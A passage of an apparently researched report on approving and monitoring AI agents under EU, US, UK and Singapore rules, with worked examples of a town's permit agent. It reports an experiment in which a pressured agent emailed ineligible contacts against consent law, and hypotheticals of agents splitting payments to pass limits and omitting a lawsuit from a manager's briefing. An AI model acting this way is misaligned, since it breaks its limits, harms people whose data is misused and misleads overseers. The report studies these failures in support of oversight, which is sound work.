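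Before a high-risk system goes into service, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The provider checks the system against requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, no outside body is involved. A town that built its own benefits agent would therefore assess its own work, and the Act does not require a separate office in the town hall to do it.

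A public body that uses such a system must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it, and update the assessment when circumstances change.

The provider must collect and analyse data about the system's performance for as long as it is in service, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's operation, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. At 4,800 actions per working day, that would be more than 600,000 entries.

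Guda and colleagues point out that Article 14 also requires a system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with oversight measures in proportion to its autonomy. The overseers must be able to interrupt it. A monthly report would hardly be enough for the benefits agent if it refused claims by itself every day.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring and benefits, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until then, any EU public body that monitors a high-risk agent in use does so for other reasons.

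### When is a change to an agent substantial?

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. A small unplanned change may therefore need a new assessment even when a large planned one does not.

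The definition might apply to the benefits agent as follows. These are interpretations of the legal text, since no court has settled such cases.

| Change to the benefits agent | Probably substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording in its letters, with the same content | No | Neither compliance nor purpose changes |
| A new model version, tested within limits that the assessment set in advance | No | The provider planned for it |
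| A new model version that makes the agent less accurate than declared | Yes, if unplanned | It affects compliance with the accuracy requirement |
| A new tool that reads another department's register | Depends | It may affect data quality, security or the risk assessment |
| A new tool that sends refusals without a clerk | Yes, if unplanned | It changes human oversight |
| Use of the agent to judge school admissions | Yes | The intended purpose changes |

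Planned model updates are the most useful case for organisations that want to avoid repeated approvals. A provider could describe in advance which models, tools and accuracy levels it expects, how it will test changes, and which results would block them. Later updates within those limits would need the provider's own test but no new assessment. The exemption for a system's own learning covers one kind of planned change, and the wording of the general definition could also cover others.

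However, an authority could reasonably reject a vague entry in the plan, such as "the model may change", because it would cover every update without showing that any of them is safe.

Silent updates are harder to handle, because the provider of the benefits agent cannot plan for a change it does not know about. The Act partly addresses this by requiring a company that supplies a tool or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access it will supply, which could include notice of updates. Suppliers of free and open-source tools, other than general-purpose AI models, are exempt, so the requirement would not cover many of the public MCP servers whose tools change without warning.

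A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. If the town buys a benefits agent and its own technicians connect the tool for sending refusals, the town may take over the vendor's obligations without intending to. The Commission has to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and agents would be a good test of them.

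### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

American federal agencies must already supervise high-impact AI while it is in use. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs agencies' management, set this requirement in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025.

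Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data and possible effects, and includes the findings of a reviewer in the agency who did not work on the system. This reviewer can be one person, so the agency does not need a separate review unit. An official must accept the remaining risk.

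While a system is in use, the agency must monitor it for changes in performance, context and data, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements and must stop using any system that still fails them. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if it would seriously obstruct critical work. Small pilots can also be exempt.

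Whether an agent counts as high-impact depends on how officials use its output. An agent that prepares summaries for caseworkers who read the files and decide for themselves may not be high-impact. If the caseworkers get busier and start accepting every summary, the agent becomes a principal basis for their decisions, even though its software hasn't changed. The agency would notice this only by observing its caseworkers.

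Agencies may not comply fully, given what Lawrence and colleagues found about earlier AI orders. M-25-21 has a stronger sanction than those orders, since agencies must discontinue non-compliant systems, but it relies largely on the agencies themselves to apply that sanction.

### Security authorisation and its three-year habit

Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act and OMB's rules, federal systems also need an authorisation to operate, signed by a senior official who accepts the system's security risk on the agency's behalf. Before the official signs, staff classify the system by the harm a breach could cause, choose security controls, put them in place and have someone assess them. The standard controls call for independent assessors for systems in the moderate and high categories.

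For many years agencies had to reauthorise a system every three years or after a significant change, an almost pure example of episodic approval. In its 2011 instructions on security reporting, OMB told agencies to replace the "static, three-year reauthorization process" with ongoing authorisation based on continuous monitoring. The official then keeps reviewing current information on the system's security, and renews or withdraws the authorisation when that information changes.

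The shift to continuous authorisation has been slow. In 2022 the Defense Department was still setting conditions for a "continuous authorisation to operate", and authorisations for up to three years remained common there. The conditions include live monitoring of security controls, active defence against attacks and a secure process for building software. In 2025 FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for the whole federal government, began to redesign its procedure around automated evidence.

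FedRAMP also introduced a scheme that sorts changes to a service by their effect. Routine changes need no special notice, larger ones require the provider to notify agencies, and a change to the service's security category needs a new assessment. The town needed roughly this kind of sorting for its 46 changes a year.

A continuous authorisation still covers only security. Monitoring the permit agent's login rights and connections would probably reveal a new email tool, but it would not show that the agent had begun to misread the zoning plan, because a wrong letter sent through an approved channel looks normal to a security team.

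### Singapore and the United Kingdom

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework recommends that, before using an agent, organisations judge whether the task suits one, limit its tools and data, and test whether it follows policy and calls its tools correctly. They should also name the people responsible and decide which actions need a person's approval, such as payments and other steps that are hard to reverse.

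The Singaporean authority recommends launching agents gradually, monitoring them continuously, and having a way to take a faulty agent offline. It also asks organisations to check whether human approval still works, since people who see many correct proposals tend to stop reading them. The framework treats approval and monitoring as parts of one process, but it doesn't specify when a new review is legally required or set a penalty for organisations that ignore its recommendations. It is better evidence of what the government considers good practice than of what Singaporean organisations do.

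The United Kingdom has no law specific to AI agents, and its guidance covers them in general documents. The government's *AI Playbook* of February 2025 tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages, test a product fully before launch and check the live version regularly. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. The report explores how the technology may develop and is not formal guidance, but the regulator says organisations remain responsible for the personal data their agents use.

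For a British council, existing law therefore matters more than advice on agents. Data protection law requires an impact assessment before high-risk use of personal data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, including a right to contest the decision and to have a person intervene. If the permit agent refused an application by itself, the council would need to make sure applicants could reach a human official from the first refusal. The council would also need to supervise the agent in use to know which decisions it was really making.

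### How much of episodic approval is law?

The clearest legal requirement for an independent office is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires every public authority, except courts acting in their judicial capacity, to appoint a data protection officer. Several authorities may share one officer. No one may instruct the officer on how to do the job, and she cannot hold another post that creates a conflict of interest. A town hall could not, for example, put her on the permit agent's development team and have her approve her own design. One person can fill the role, so the law protects the officer's independence without requiring a large department.

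The GDPR requires an organisation to seek its data protection officer's advice when it assesses a project's impact, but the organisation makes the decision. If serious risk remains, it must consult the data protection authority before starting. The vetoes that German officials described must therefore rest on something else, such as internal rules or managers who are unwilling to overrule the officer. An organisation can change these without new legislation.

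Under the GDPR, the data protection officer must also monitor compliance after launch, and the organisation must review its data protection impact assessment at least when the risk changes. An agency that never hears from the officer after approval falls short of what the GDPR provides for. In the United States, M-25-21 is the clearest example of a rule that already requires supervision during use, since an agency cannot satisfy it with a launch document alone.

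The law requires some checks at fixed moments, such as an impact assessment under data protection law and, from December 2027, a conformity assessment for high-risk systems. Many organisations stop checking a system once they have approved it, but these laws do not call for that. This looks like a habit, and the history of federal security authorisation suggests that such habits can last. Agencies kept renewing authorisations every three years after OMB had told them they no longer needed to.

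One reason may be that the two duties leave different kinds of proof. An assessment before launch produces a dated, signed document, and an inspector can see at once if it is missing. "Ongoing monitoring" has no obvious finished form, so an organisation can believe it complies just because it stores logs. A town that wanted to keep its legal footing while supervising its agent more closely could start by writing down who reads the logs, how often, and what finding would make that person stop the agent.

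## How have organisations changed who approves agents and what they approve?

Some organisations have changed who approves agents by putting builders and reviewers on one committee or project team. Others have begun moving from approving one version of a system towards bounded approval, which covers a range of actions. An organisation can make either change without the other, since a new committee can still approve fixed versions and a data protection officer working alone could advise on a range of actions.

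### What the German officials praised

Officials in the German study often described reviews as adversarial, but those who had worked in other arrangements told Schmitz and colleagues that their projects were more successful and went through review more smoothly.

One such arrangement was a steering team, in which experts from several units manage a project together with the reviewers. The data protection officer would then learn at the start that the permit agent will read old case files, while the developers can still leave out neighbours' objections without rebuilding anything. Officials also mentioned informal networks of AI specialists from many units. These networks cannot approve projects, but a member from the surveying office can tell the building office that the land register is about to change, which it might otherwise learn from a letter containing an error. One official who already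 worked in such structures credited them with "unlocking the potential" of many projects.

The study doesn't report how many officials had this experience or how they judged success. The projects with steering teams might also have gone better without them, because managers may set up these teams for the projects they care about most, and people who join one may already get on well with the reviewers.

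Schmitz and colleagues infer a broader model from these accounts, the matrix organisation. In a matrix, an employee answers to two superiors instead of one, usually one for her department and one for a subject that cuts across departments. A permit clerk might supervise the agent day to day under the head of the building department, while a central AI office sets the rules she applies and answers the questions she cannot. The researchers did not observe a complete matrix in any of the six agencies, and they leave open which features of such models suit agents for future research to determine. The town would also have to settle beforehand whose decision counts when the two superiors disagree, for example if the head of department wants to keep a faulty agent running because of a long backlog and the central office wants it stopped.

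### Committees in public bodies and companies

Some committees exist because the government required them. The US memorandum M-25-21 gave the larger federal agencies 90 days to convene an AI governance board, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*. One of these agencies, the General Services Administration (GSA), handles property and purchasing for the federal government and describes its board in its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*. The Federal Reserve Board's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, last updated in October 2025, explains how the US central bank governs its own use of AI.

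The most detailed account from a company is *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, 2026), a briefing from an MIT research centre. In 2025 the researchers interviewed 17 leaders at a global financial firm they call FinCo.

| Body | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board, AI Program Team | Senior and supporting staff, with a risk team that includes compliance specialists | Decides whether a use is permissible, sends it for impact assessment and approves it |
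| Federal Reserve Board, Technology Oversight Committee | Chief operating, information, financial, data and AI officers, and executives from several divisions | Reviews organisation-wide AI investments |
| GSA, governance board | Chief AI officer as chair | Sets limits on risk and decides on all uses that affect safety or rights |
| FinCo, regional committees | Staff from several functions | Review low- and medium-risk proposals every month |
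| FinCo, corporate committee | Staff from several functions | Reviews high-risk proposals every quarter |

The Federal Reserve Board also has a working group that spans its units and main compliance offices. Its chief AI officer must personally approve every high-impact use. The Board is still developing a framework that would let lower levels of the organisation approve less risky uses. It does not publish a meeting schedule or any figures on how long approval takes.

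GSA has a board and a smaller body that receives proposals and writes the scheme for scoring risk. The board's name has varied between documents (AI Governance Board, EDGE Board and, on a page that GSA updated in October 2026, SI Governance Board), but the division of work between the two bodies has stayed much the same.

Only the FinCo study reports an effect on speed, and it was negative. A low-risk agent prototype that used no sensitive data took six months to get approval. Employees needed consent from both the legal team and a committee just to use FinGPT, an internal platform designed for safe experiments. Outside the committee, the risk, compliance, legal, purchasing and architecture teams each kept their own criteria, so project teams still had to go through parallel reviews. Many went back to unapproved tools, and FinCo's board ordered a redesign.

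FinCo had no formal AI approval before it set up the committees, so its experience cannot show whether the committees were slower than separate offices would have been. Van der Meulen and colleagues rely on what leaders told them, and companies that may prefer lighter governance, including several large banks, fund their research centre. The six-month delay is still a useful counterexample to the idea that bringing the functions together is enough.

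A central group at Johnson & Johnson, the pharmaceutical company, reviewed nearly 900 uses of generative AI for ethical, regulatory and compliance risks, its chief information officer, Jim Swanson, says in Greylock's *Gen AI Present and Future*. According to the news summary *AI Insights from Big Pharma*, the company found that 10 to 15 per cent of the uses produced about 80 per cent of the value and then moved responsibility for AI projects to its departments. The experiments lasted roughly a year according to that summary and about three years according to PYMNTS's *Johnson & Johnson*. The company reportedly made the change to concentrate on valuable projects, so it is weak evidence about whether the central group approved projects too slowly.

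Advisers recommend fuller committees than these organisations describe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a template charter for a council with an external member, monthly meetings and the power to refuse any deployment or halt any system. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a systematic review, collects recommendations that committees include data scientists, clinicians, lawyers, ethicists and patients. For the permit agent, the equivalent of patients would be residents who apply for permits. Neither the Federal Reserve Board nor FinCo describes having such members.

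### Why a committee is not enough

A committee that meets at intervals still gives episodic approval. If proposals arrive at random times, the average wait for a first meeting is half the interval, or about two weeks for a monthly committee and six and a half weeks for a quarterly one. Each request for more information adds another full interval. The permit agent changes 46 times a year, so a quarterly committee would face 11 or 12 changes at each meeting and would mostly discuss versions the developers had already replaced.

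The template charter partly deals with this by requiring an extraordinary session after a serious escalation, but routine changes would still have to wait. The council in the template also sets how much autonomy agents may have for each class of task. These decisions stay valid through many small changes, so the council has fewer individual cases to consider.

### Can a reviewer join a project and remain independent?

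Organisations can also avoid the queue by placing a reviewer in the project team. At another financial firm in the MIT briefing, the team building a data platform included a risk officer from the first day, and it later passed a full audit with no findings. *How Control Functions Can Enable AI Ambition at Scale*, from the consultancy Bain, describes a bank that put risk specialists in its product teams and had fewer handoffs and faster delivery, but it doesn't name the bank or give figures.

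The objection is that a reviewer who attends every meeting comes to share the team's deadline and its hopes for the launch. By the time she sees a serious fault, she may have helped design it. American bank supervisors had this problem in mind in 2011 when they asked for critics with an incentive to challenge a model. The clean audit doesn't rule this problem out, because auditors who relied on documents the risk officer helped write could have missed the same faults.

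Article 38 of the EU's GDPR requires organisations to involve their data protection officer "properly and in a timely manner" in all matters of personal data. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and nobody may dismiss or penalise her for doing her job. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the company X-FAB Dresden that an officer can have a conflict of interest if another of her duties involves deciding the purposes and methods of processing personal data.

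The officer could therefore attend every meeting of the permit agent's steering team, ask why the agent needs old objections, and put her disagreement in writing. She should not vote on which files the agent reads, because she would then be helping to decide how the town uses the data.

The GDPR gives no such protection to security or legal reviewers, so an organisation would need its own rules for them, such as barring the project manager from assessing their performance and letting them take objections to someone outside the team. GSA's plan applies a version of this principle by requiring the board's policies to support the legal authority of existing officials and not override it. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) recommends that internal auditors, a board risk committee or an outside firm examine who has authority over an agent's design. It warns against leaving that authority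 solely with the technology managers who deploy the agent.

### How a bounded approval works

The town could draw up a bounded approval for the permit agent in these steps. The figures are invented.

1. **Purpose.** The agent may tell residents whether a garage, shed or fence needs a permit. It may not answer questions about other buildings.
2. **Tools.** It may read the land register, the zoning plan and the heritage list, and it may write letters. The software blocks every other tool.
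3. **Data.** It may open only the files for the plot in question, without neighbours' objections.
4. **Spending.** It may refund a fee of up to €50 per case, and no more than €500 a day in total.
5. **Reversibility.** It may ask for a missing drawing by itself, because the office can easily withdraw the request. A clerk must confirm any letter that could lead a resident to start building or give up a project.
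6. **New reviews.** A new tool, a new kind of data or a new purpose needs a full review. A new model version does not, provided it passes a test on old permit cases.
7. **Expiry.** The approval ends after a year unless a named manager renews it.

If these limits covered all 20 edits to the instructions, all four new models, nine of the 12 changes to tools, and seven of the ten changes to data and local rules, only six of the 46 changes would need a full review, fewer than the eight that one team can complete in a year. The other 40 would still need an automatic test, and someone would have to keep the test cases up to date.

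Medical devices provide a precedent for bounded approval. *From scanner to scalpel* explains that American manufacturers can submit a change control plan, which specifies certain future modifications and how they will develop, validate and introduce them. Like the EU AI Act's rules on planned modifications, these plans limit how a product may change. A bounded approval for an agent must also limit what the agent may do when nothing has changed.

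### A theory of approving classes of actions

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that such an approval can count as real control. When a system makes operational decisions automatically, executives may have already exercised their authority by approving its objectives, thresholds and permissions. They then govern the policy and its exceptions, and do not need to inspect every transaction. If actions follow one another too quickly for anyone to intervene, the organisation may need to restrict them and make them reversible before the agent starts.

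Hill also describes how an approval can become unsound even when everyone does their job competently. A tester might report that the permit agent is accurate for garages in ordinary residential streets but that she has not tested conservation areas. The project manager shortens this to "accurate in testing, some cases still open", and the executive reads in a summary that the agent is accurate. Hill calls this loss of conditions "qualification attrition". In a bounded approval, the tester's condition could become a limit, so that the software sends every case in a conservation area to a clerk even if the executive never heard of the condition.

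Hill's theory is untested. He built it from existing literature without collecting data, and he lists results that would count against it. His argument about agents draws on the German interviews, which he describes as emerging and context-specific, so it adds no independent evidence to them. He also recognises that a limit gives little control if nobody can use it to interrupt the work, and that overly strict limits may preserve poor human practice.

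### When an agent stays within its limits

Badly written limits can permit what they were supposed to prevent. *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, describes a hypothetical agent that may spend at most $1,000 per transaction. Asked to pay $5,000, it makes five transfers of $1,000, and each passes the check. Another hypothetical agent may look up individual customers and builds a database from 200 permitted searches.

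In these thought experiments, a limit of €50 per refund would allow any total if the permit agent could issue repeated refunds for one case, so the approval also needs limits per case and per day. Forrester describes a stricter solution, in which the software ties each payment to an invoice and accepts only one payment per invoice, however many times the agent tries. The limit then doesn't depend on anyone predicting what the agent will do. A limit on one agent cannot catch violations that involve several agents or several kinds of data, as in the sequences that Kaptein and colleagues analyse.

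Human confirmation has a similar weakness. Forrester's analyst describes an agent that gives a manager three points in favour of a supplier but omits a lawsuit and a failed audit. The manager approves, and the log shows that a person was involved. A clerk who confirms the permit agent's letters would therefore need to see the zoning entry itself as well as the agent's summary of it.

### Stricter review for riskier uses

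One highly regulated organisation in the MIT briefing uses three levels of review. High-risk projects go to the full committee, medium-risk projects can proceed on self-service platforms with built-in controls, and teams with low-risk projects work on their own with approved tools. Staff decide the level from a simple form, without waiting for a meeting. They also periodically check whether a project's risk has grown, which could catch a small pilot that much of the company has come to depend on.

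This is the closest van der Meulen and colleagues come to describing bounded approval in use, but it concerns generative AI in general and they report no approval times for it. Their claim that organisations with well-developed "minimum viable policy" made complex decisions in half the time comes from earlier research on policies in general. The Federal Reserve Board has some of the same elements, because it keeps lists of approved models, tools, computing environments and data, but staff still have to submit each use to the AI Program.

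Consultants and advisory bodies recommend similar arrangements. In *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model* (2026), BCG says that risk, legal, security and engineering staff often review the same submission and reach different conclusions. It proposes separate review lanes, and illustrates one with a hypothetical company that extends an approved customer service chatbot to a new product and adds call summaries. Only high or novel risks would get a full review by experts from several functions.

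*Where should governments start with agentic AI?*, written by Ommundsen for the World Economic Forum, recommends "bounded autonomy", small pilots and regular reassessment. The underlying report assessed 70 government functions and rated half of them high or medium for readiness. Capgemini, a consultancy that sells such projects, helped write the report. These recommendations are not evidence that tiered review makes agents safer.

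### Small firms without a committee

A small firm may have nobody to put on a committee. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (SME means small and medium-sized enterprise), Voroshilov (2026) tested what such a firm could do instead. The experiment simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, no security department and a compliance consultant for two days a month. An agent running on the model deepseek-chat had access to 415 invented contact records and had to email quarterly results to clients.

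Only existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to marketing were eligible. In the main comparison, 14 people met these conditions. Using personal data for direct marketing without consent is a crime in Hong Kong, punishable by up to three years in prison. In one configuration, the agent's instructions included a sentence stating the task and the three eligibility conditions. In the other, the instructions stated only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting.

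Whenever the agent reported that it had finished, a simulated manager complained. The manager wrote that the partners had hoped for better coverage and asked for "a serious number by end of day", but never named an ineligible group or gave permission to ignore a condition. If the agent asked for guidance, it got an evasive answer, such as an instruction to use its own judgement. Voroshilov ran each configuration 15 times.

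| Configuration | Pressure messages | Runs with a search beyond the eligible group | Runs with emails to ineligible people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose stated | 3 | 15 | 2 |
| Purpose stated | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Purpose vague | 6 | 15 | 13 |
| Purpose vague, then all four controls added | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, without the restriction on searches | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Same, with only the log and the check before sending | 6 | 15 | 0 |

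The abstract compares two breaches with 13, but the two occurred in runs with three messages and the 13 in runs with six. With six messages in both configurations, the counts are four and 13. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 400 experiments, so the sentence about the purpose very probably made a difference. It was not enough by itself, since more than a quarter of the runs with it still ended in a breach.

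In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people. The paper states that 94 per cent of them had given no demonstrable consent, but it counts only 131 such people, or 60 per cent. The higher figure matches the share who were ineligible for any reason, 206 of 220.

The four controls resemble a small bounded approval. The agent's purpose appears in its instructions at every turn, the search tool returns only eligible contacts, a log records what the agent was allowed to do and what it did, and a program checks each email before it is sent. With all four, the agent reached all 14 eligible clients in 13 of the 15 runs, usually in about 20 steps. Limiting what the agent could find worked better than blocking emails at the end. When only the log and the final check remained, the agent tried to email ineligible people between two and 12 times per run. The check stopped every attempt, but the runs took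 38 to 51 steps and two of them reached nobody.

The results do not fully support Voroshilov's conclusion that each control is sufficient by itself, because no configuration had only the restriction on searches, and the log does not change behaviour. Voroshilov also claims that the agent drops whichever condition is easiest to drop, regardless of its legal importance. But in one dataset it kept the consent condition and dropped the investor classification, which gave it 94 candidates, when dropping consent would have given it 140. The agent may have given consent some weight as long as it had another way to find more names.

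Voroshilov alone judged what counted as a breach, developed the controls after seeing the effect of the stated purpose, and has a commercial interest in AI governance advice. The only test on another model, GPT-4o, was two runs that ended early and didn't include the controls. The experiment shows that this failure can happen and that simple limits can prevent it in one simulated firm, but not how often real firms have the problem. Even without pressure, about a tenth of recipients had conflicting records, so no limit on the agent could establish whether they were eligible.

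*When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) also favours short, specific controls where resources are limited. It reports that giving an agent a comprehensive governance procedure before its task helps only if the model has reasoning capacity to spare. For ordinary deployments, it recommends starting with lightweight checks on actions, such as whether a change to a record was saved. With the most capable models, replacing a uniform procedure with a definition of the finished task for each case raised the success rate from 40 to 68 per cent in prior authorisation, where an insurer approves a treatment in advance.

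*The Integrator Advantage* (2026) proposes a "minimal" set of 14 items for small and medium-sized companies, including a register of agents, separate business and technical owners, an incident process and a kill switch. A firm that has a consultant for two days a month would struggle to maintain all of them.

Even a one-sentence statement of purpose should be written by a suitable person. In a small firm, the manager who wants more emails may also configure the agent, and could remove its conditions on a bad day. The consultant could instead write the conditions and be the only one with permission to change them. That would take a few hours of the two days and modestly separate the person who benefits from the agent from the person who sets its limits.

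## What does continuous monitoring involve, and does it work?

Continuous monitoring is supposed to check whether an agent stays within the limits set by a bounded approval. It has several parts, and an organisation that says it monitors its agents may have only one or two of them. If the town records every action its permit agent takes but nobody can switch the agent off, the town has little control over it.

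The idea comes from accounting. In 1989 the researchers Michael Groomer and Uday Murthy proposed building small audit programs into a company's database software to record suspicious transactions as they happened. Two years later Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described a system at AT&T Bell Laboratories that continually took figures from a large billing system, compared them with expected values and alerted auditors to differences. They called this continuous auditing. It suits billing because a program can work out what an invoice should add up to, but it is much harder to write a program that can work out what a letter about a garage in a conservation area should say.

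### The parts of a monitoring system

Monitoring starts with a register that lists each agent with its owner, purpose, model, tools and current approval. The register can show, for example, that an agent's owner has left the town hall or that its approval ran out in March. It doesn't record how agents behave, and it misses agents that staff build without reporting them. The town could find some of these unreported agents by comparing the register with login records and model providers' bills.

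The next part is the execution trace. For each of the permit agent's 12 actions in a case, the town would record the case number, time, model version, tool, and what the agent sent and received. If a resident complains about a wrong letter, a clerk can see from the trace that the agent read an outdated zoning plan. The trace often doesn't show why the agent chose that plan, because some models provide no record of their reasoning, and the reasoning others write down may not be what led to the action. The trace also omits anything the agent did through an unlogged connection.

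Automatic rules check the entries as they arrive and raise an alert or block an action. They are good at catching faults that someone has described in advance, such as a second refund in the same case, and they work at night. They can also react to changes across many cases, such as the share of residents told they need a permit doubling in a week. They will usually miss a letter that misstates the law if the agent used the right tools in the right order.

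Rules also raise false alarms, which can outnumber the real ones when faults are rare. Suppose four of the permit agent's 400 daily cases go wrong, and a rule flags 90 per cent of the faulty cases and 5 per cent of the sound ones. It would produce 3.6 real alerts and 19.8 false ones a day, so only about 15 per cent of the alerts would be real. If the town cut the false alarms to 1 per cent of sound cases, nearly half of the alerts would be real.

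People therefore also need to read a sample of the cases that no rule has flagged. A clerk may notice that a letter is technically correct but that no resident could understand it, a problem nobody had thought to write a rule for. But sampling is poor at finding rare faults. If the clerk reads 20 of the day's 400 cases at random and four of the 400 are faulty, she has about a 19 per cent chance of seeing at least one. She would have only a 5 per cent chance of catching a serious fault that happened once. Sampling is better for estimating the overall error rate. After 20 working days without finding a fault, she could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about 0.75 per cent, provided she recognises a fault when she sees one.

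Monitoring protects residents only if someone has the authority to stop the agent. That person needs to be on duty whenever the agent is running and able to stop a single case, a single tool or the whole service. The office also needs a way to handle 400 cases a day while the agent is off, or its managers will hesitate to turn it off. Stopping the agent doesn't undo its earlier decisions. The town can withdraw a letter, but if the resident has already poured the foundations, the town can only limit the damage.

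Finally, what the monitors find should change the approval. If they find that the agent makes mistakes in conservation areas, the town could stop it from handling those cases and add some of them to the test that every new model version has to pass.

### A coffee shop run by four agents

In *Agent Behavior Mining* (June 2026), researchers at the software company SAP tried to make traces useful to managers as well as programmers. They used process mining, which takes the records that business software keeps and reconstructs how work is actually done. Their example was a simulated coffee shop's order-to-cash process, which runs from a customer's order to the payment. One agent took orders, and the others managed the stock, made the drinks and handled refunds.

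Eighteen practitioners used the shop for an hour and produced 371 traces. The researchers had deliberately caused some failures, including invented information and agents stuck in loops. They converted the traces into a standard event log that existing process mining software can read. Each entry has a case number, a time and a type, such as a language model call, a tool call or a handover to another agent. The case number also solves the problem Guda and colleagues found in consumer credit, where nobody could match the logged tool calls to individual applicants.

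The software compared the traces with the intended process and found, for example, that the order agent had skipped calculating the total. It also grouped similar orders by the route the agents had taken. In 13 of them the barista agent estimated the preparation time before making the drink, and in four it didn't. The simulation cost $9.82 in model fees, less than three cents per case.

The participants then explored the results on dashboards for half an hour and filled in a questionnaire. Fourteen of the 18 chose the comparison of different routes as one of the most valuable views, nine chose the agents' performance and eight chose compliance. Thirteen found the results helpful or very helpful, and 15 reported at least a moderate improvement in transparency. An enterprise architect also wanted a written paragraph explaining how the agents had reached the final result.

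Practitioners said they found the dashboards useful, but the researchers didn't measure whether the dashboards helped anyone find a fault or make a better decision. All participants had just heard a half-hour briefing that covered the risks of invisible agent behaviour, which probably made the dashboards more attractive. Compliance might have ranked higher if the group had included compliance staff. SAP sells process mining software, so its researchers had an interest in the result, although they list most of these limits themselves.

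The researchers knew which failures they had induced, so they could have run a stronger test by asking half the participants to find them with the dashboards and the other half with ordinary logs, then comparing the number found, the false alarms and the time taken. The 371 traces also cannot show how often agents fail in a real business, because the researchers induced the failures.

### Where people need to check

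Monitoring every step by hand is too expensive, so an organisation has to choose which steps people check. In *The Stochastic Gap*, a preprint from March 2026, Pal and Bhattacharya suggest basing this choice on records of how staff previously did the work. Their data cover 251,734 cases from a multinational company's purchasing department, with almost 1.6 million events from purchase request to invoice payment.

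They ask how often the log gives too few examples of a decision to learn from. A decision here is a pair made up of a situation s, such as an invoice having arrived, and the next action a, such as clearing it. Their measure, which they call state-action blind mass, is

B(τ) = Σ d(s, a) · 1{N(s, a) < τ}

N(s, a) is the number of times the pair appears in the log, and d(s, a) is its share of all decisions. The term 1{…} is 1 if the pair appears fewer than τ times and 0 otherwise. B(1000) is the share of decisions that belong to pairs appearing fewer than 1,000 times in the log.

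| Description of the situation | Different situations | B(200) | B(1000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last activity only | 42 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Also the type of item and a rule for checking its invoice | 190 | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Also the value, and whether a person or a system acted | 668 | 4.6% | 12.5% |

With the threshold held at 1,000, the share with little support almost quadruples as the description becomes more detailed. The abstract attributes a rise from 1.65 to 12.53 per cent to the added detail, but both figures are for the most detailed description, at thresholds of 50 and 1,000.

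Some of the growth is automatic. Adding detail splits the same records into smaller groups, so the share can never fall, and even a useless detail such as the day of the week would tend to raise it. The choice of 1,000 examples is also arbitrary. Still, the result is a useful warning that a log of 1.6 million events can contain few examples of particular decisions. A town with a few thousand old permit files would have far fewer examples.

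Pal and Bhattacharya then define a rule that refers a decision to a person if its situation appears fewer than 50 times in the log, if the sums involved are too large, or if staff in that situation took too many different next steps. They measure this variation by entropy, in bits. Two equally common next steps give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. A higher entropy limit allows the agent to handle more ambiguous situations.

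With a limit of 2 bits, 72.2 per cent of decisions could go ahead without a person, but only 49.6 per cent of complete cases could. With a limit of 1.5 bits, the shares were 53.3 and 7.1 per cent. The shares differ because a case needs a person if even one of its decisions is referred. At the 1.5-bit limit, a vendor could truthfully claim that its agent handles more than half of all decisions alone, while staff still had to deal with 93 per cent of cases.

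### What a stricter limit costs

The same paper tests the rule with a simple simulated agent. The agent learned from the first 80 per cent of cases and, in the remaining 50,347, always chose the step that staff had taken most often in that situation. The researchers counted a step as wrong if it differed from what staff did. This method may count acceptable steps as wrong, and it treats every human decision as correct.

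The formula for the average cost of a case can be written as

C = c_A · T + (c_H − c_A) · H

T is the number of decisions in a case and H the number that go to a person. c_A is the cost of a decision by the agent and c_H the cost of one by a person. The test cases have about 5.53 decisions each. Suppose the agent's decisions cost €0.05 and a person's cost €2 (the paper gives no prices). With the 2-bit limit, 2.26 decisions per case go to a person, so

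C = 0.05 × 5.53 + 1.95 × 2.26 ≈ €4.68

An extended version of the formula adds a penalty for each wrong step the agent takes alone. The number of such steps follows from the accuracy the paper reports for the simulated agent.

| Limit | Decisions by people per case | Wrong steps by the agent per case | Cost before errors | Cost if an error costs €1 | Cost if an error costs €5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
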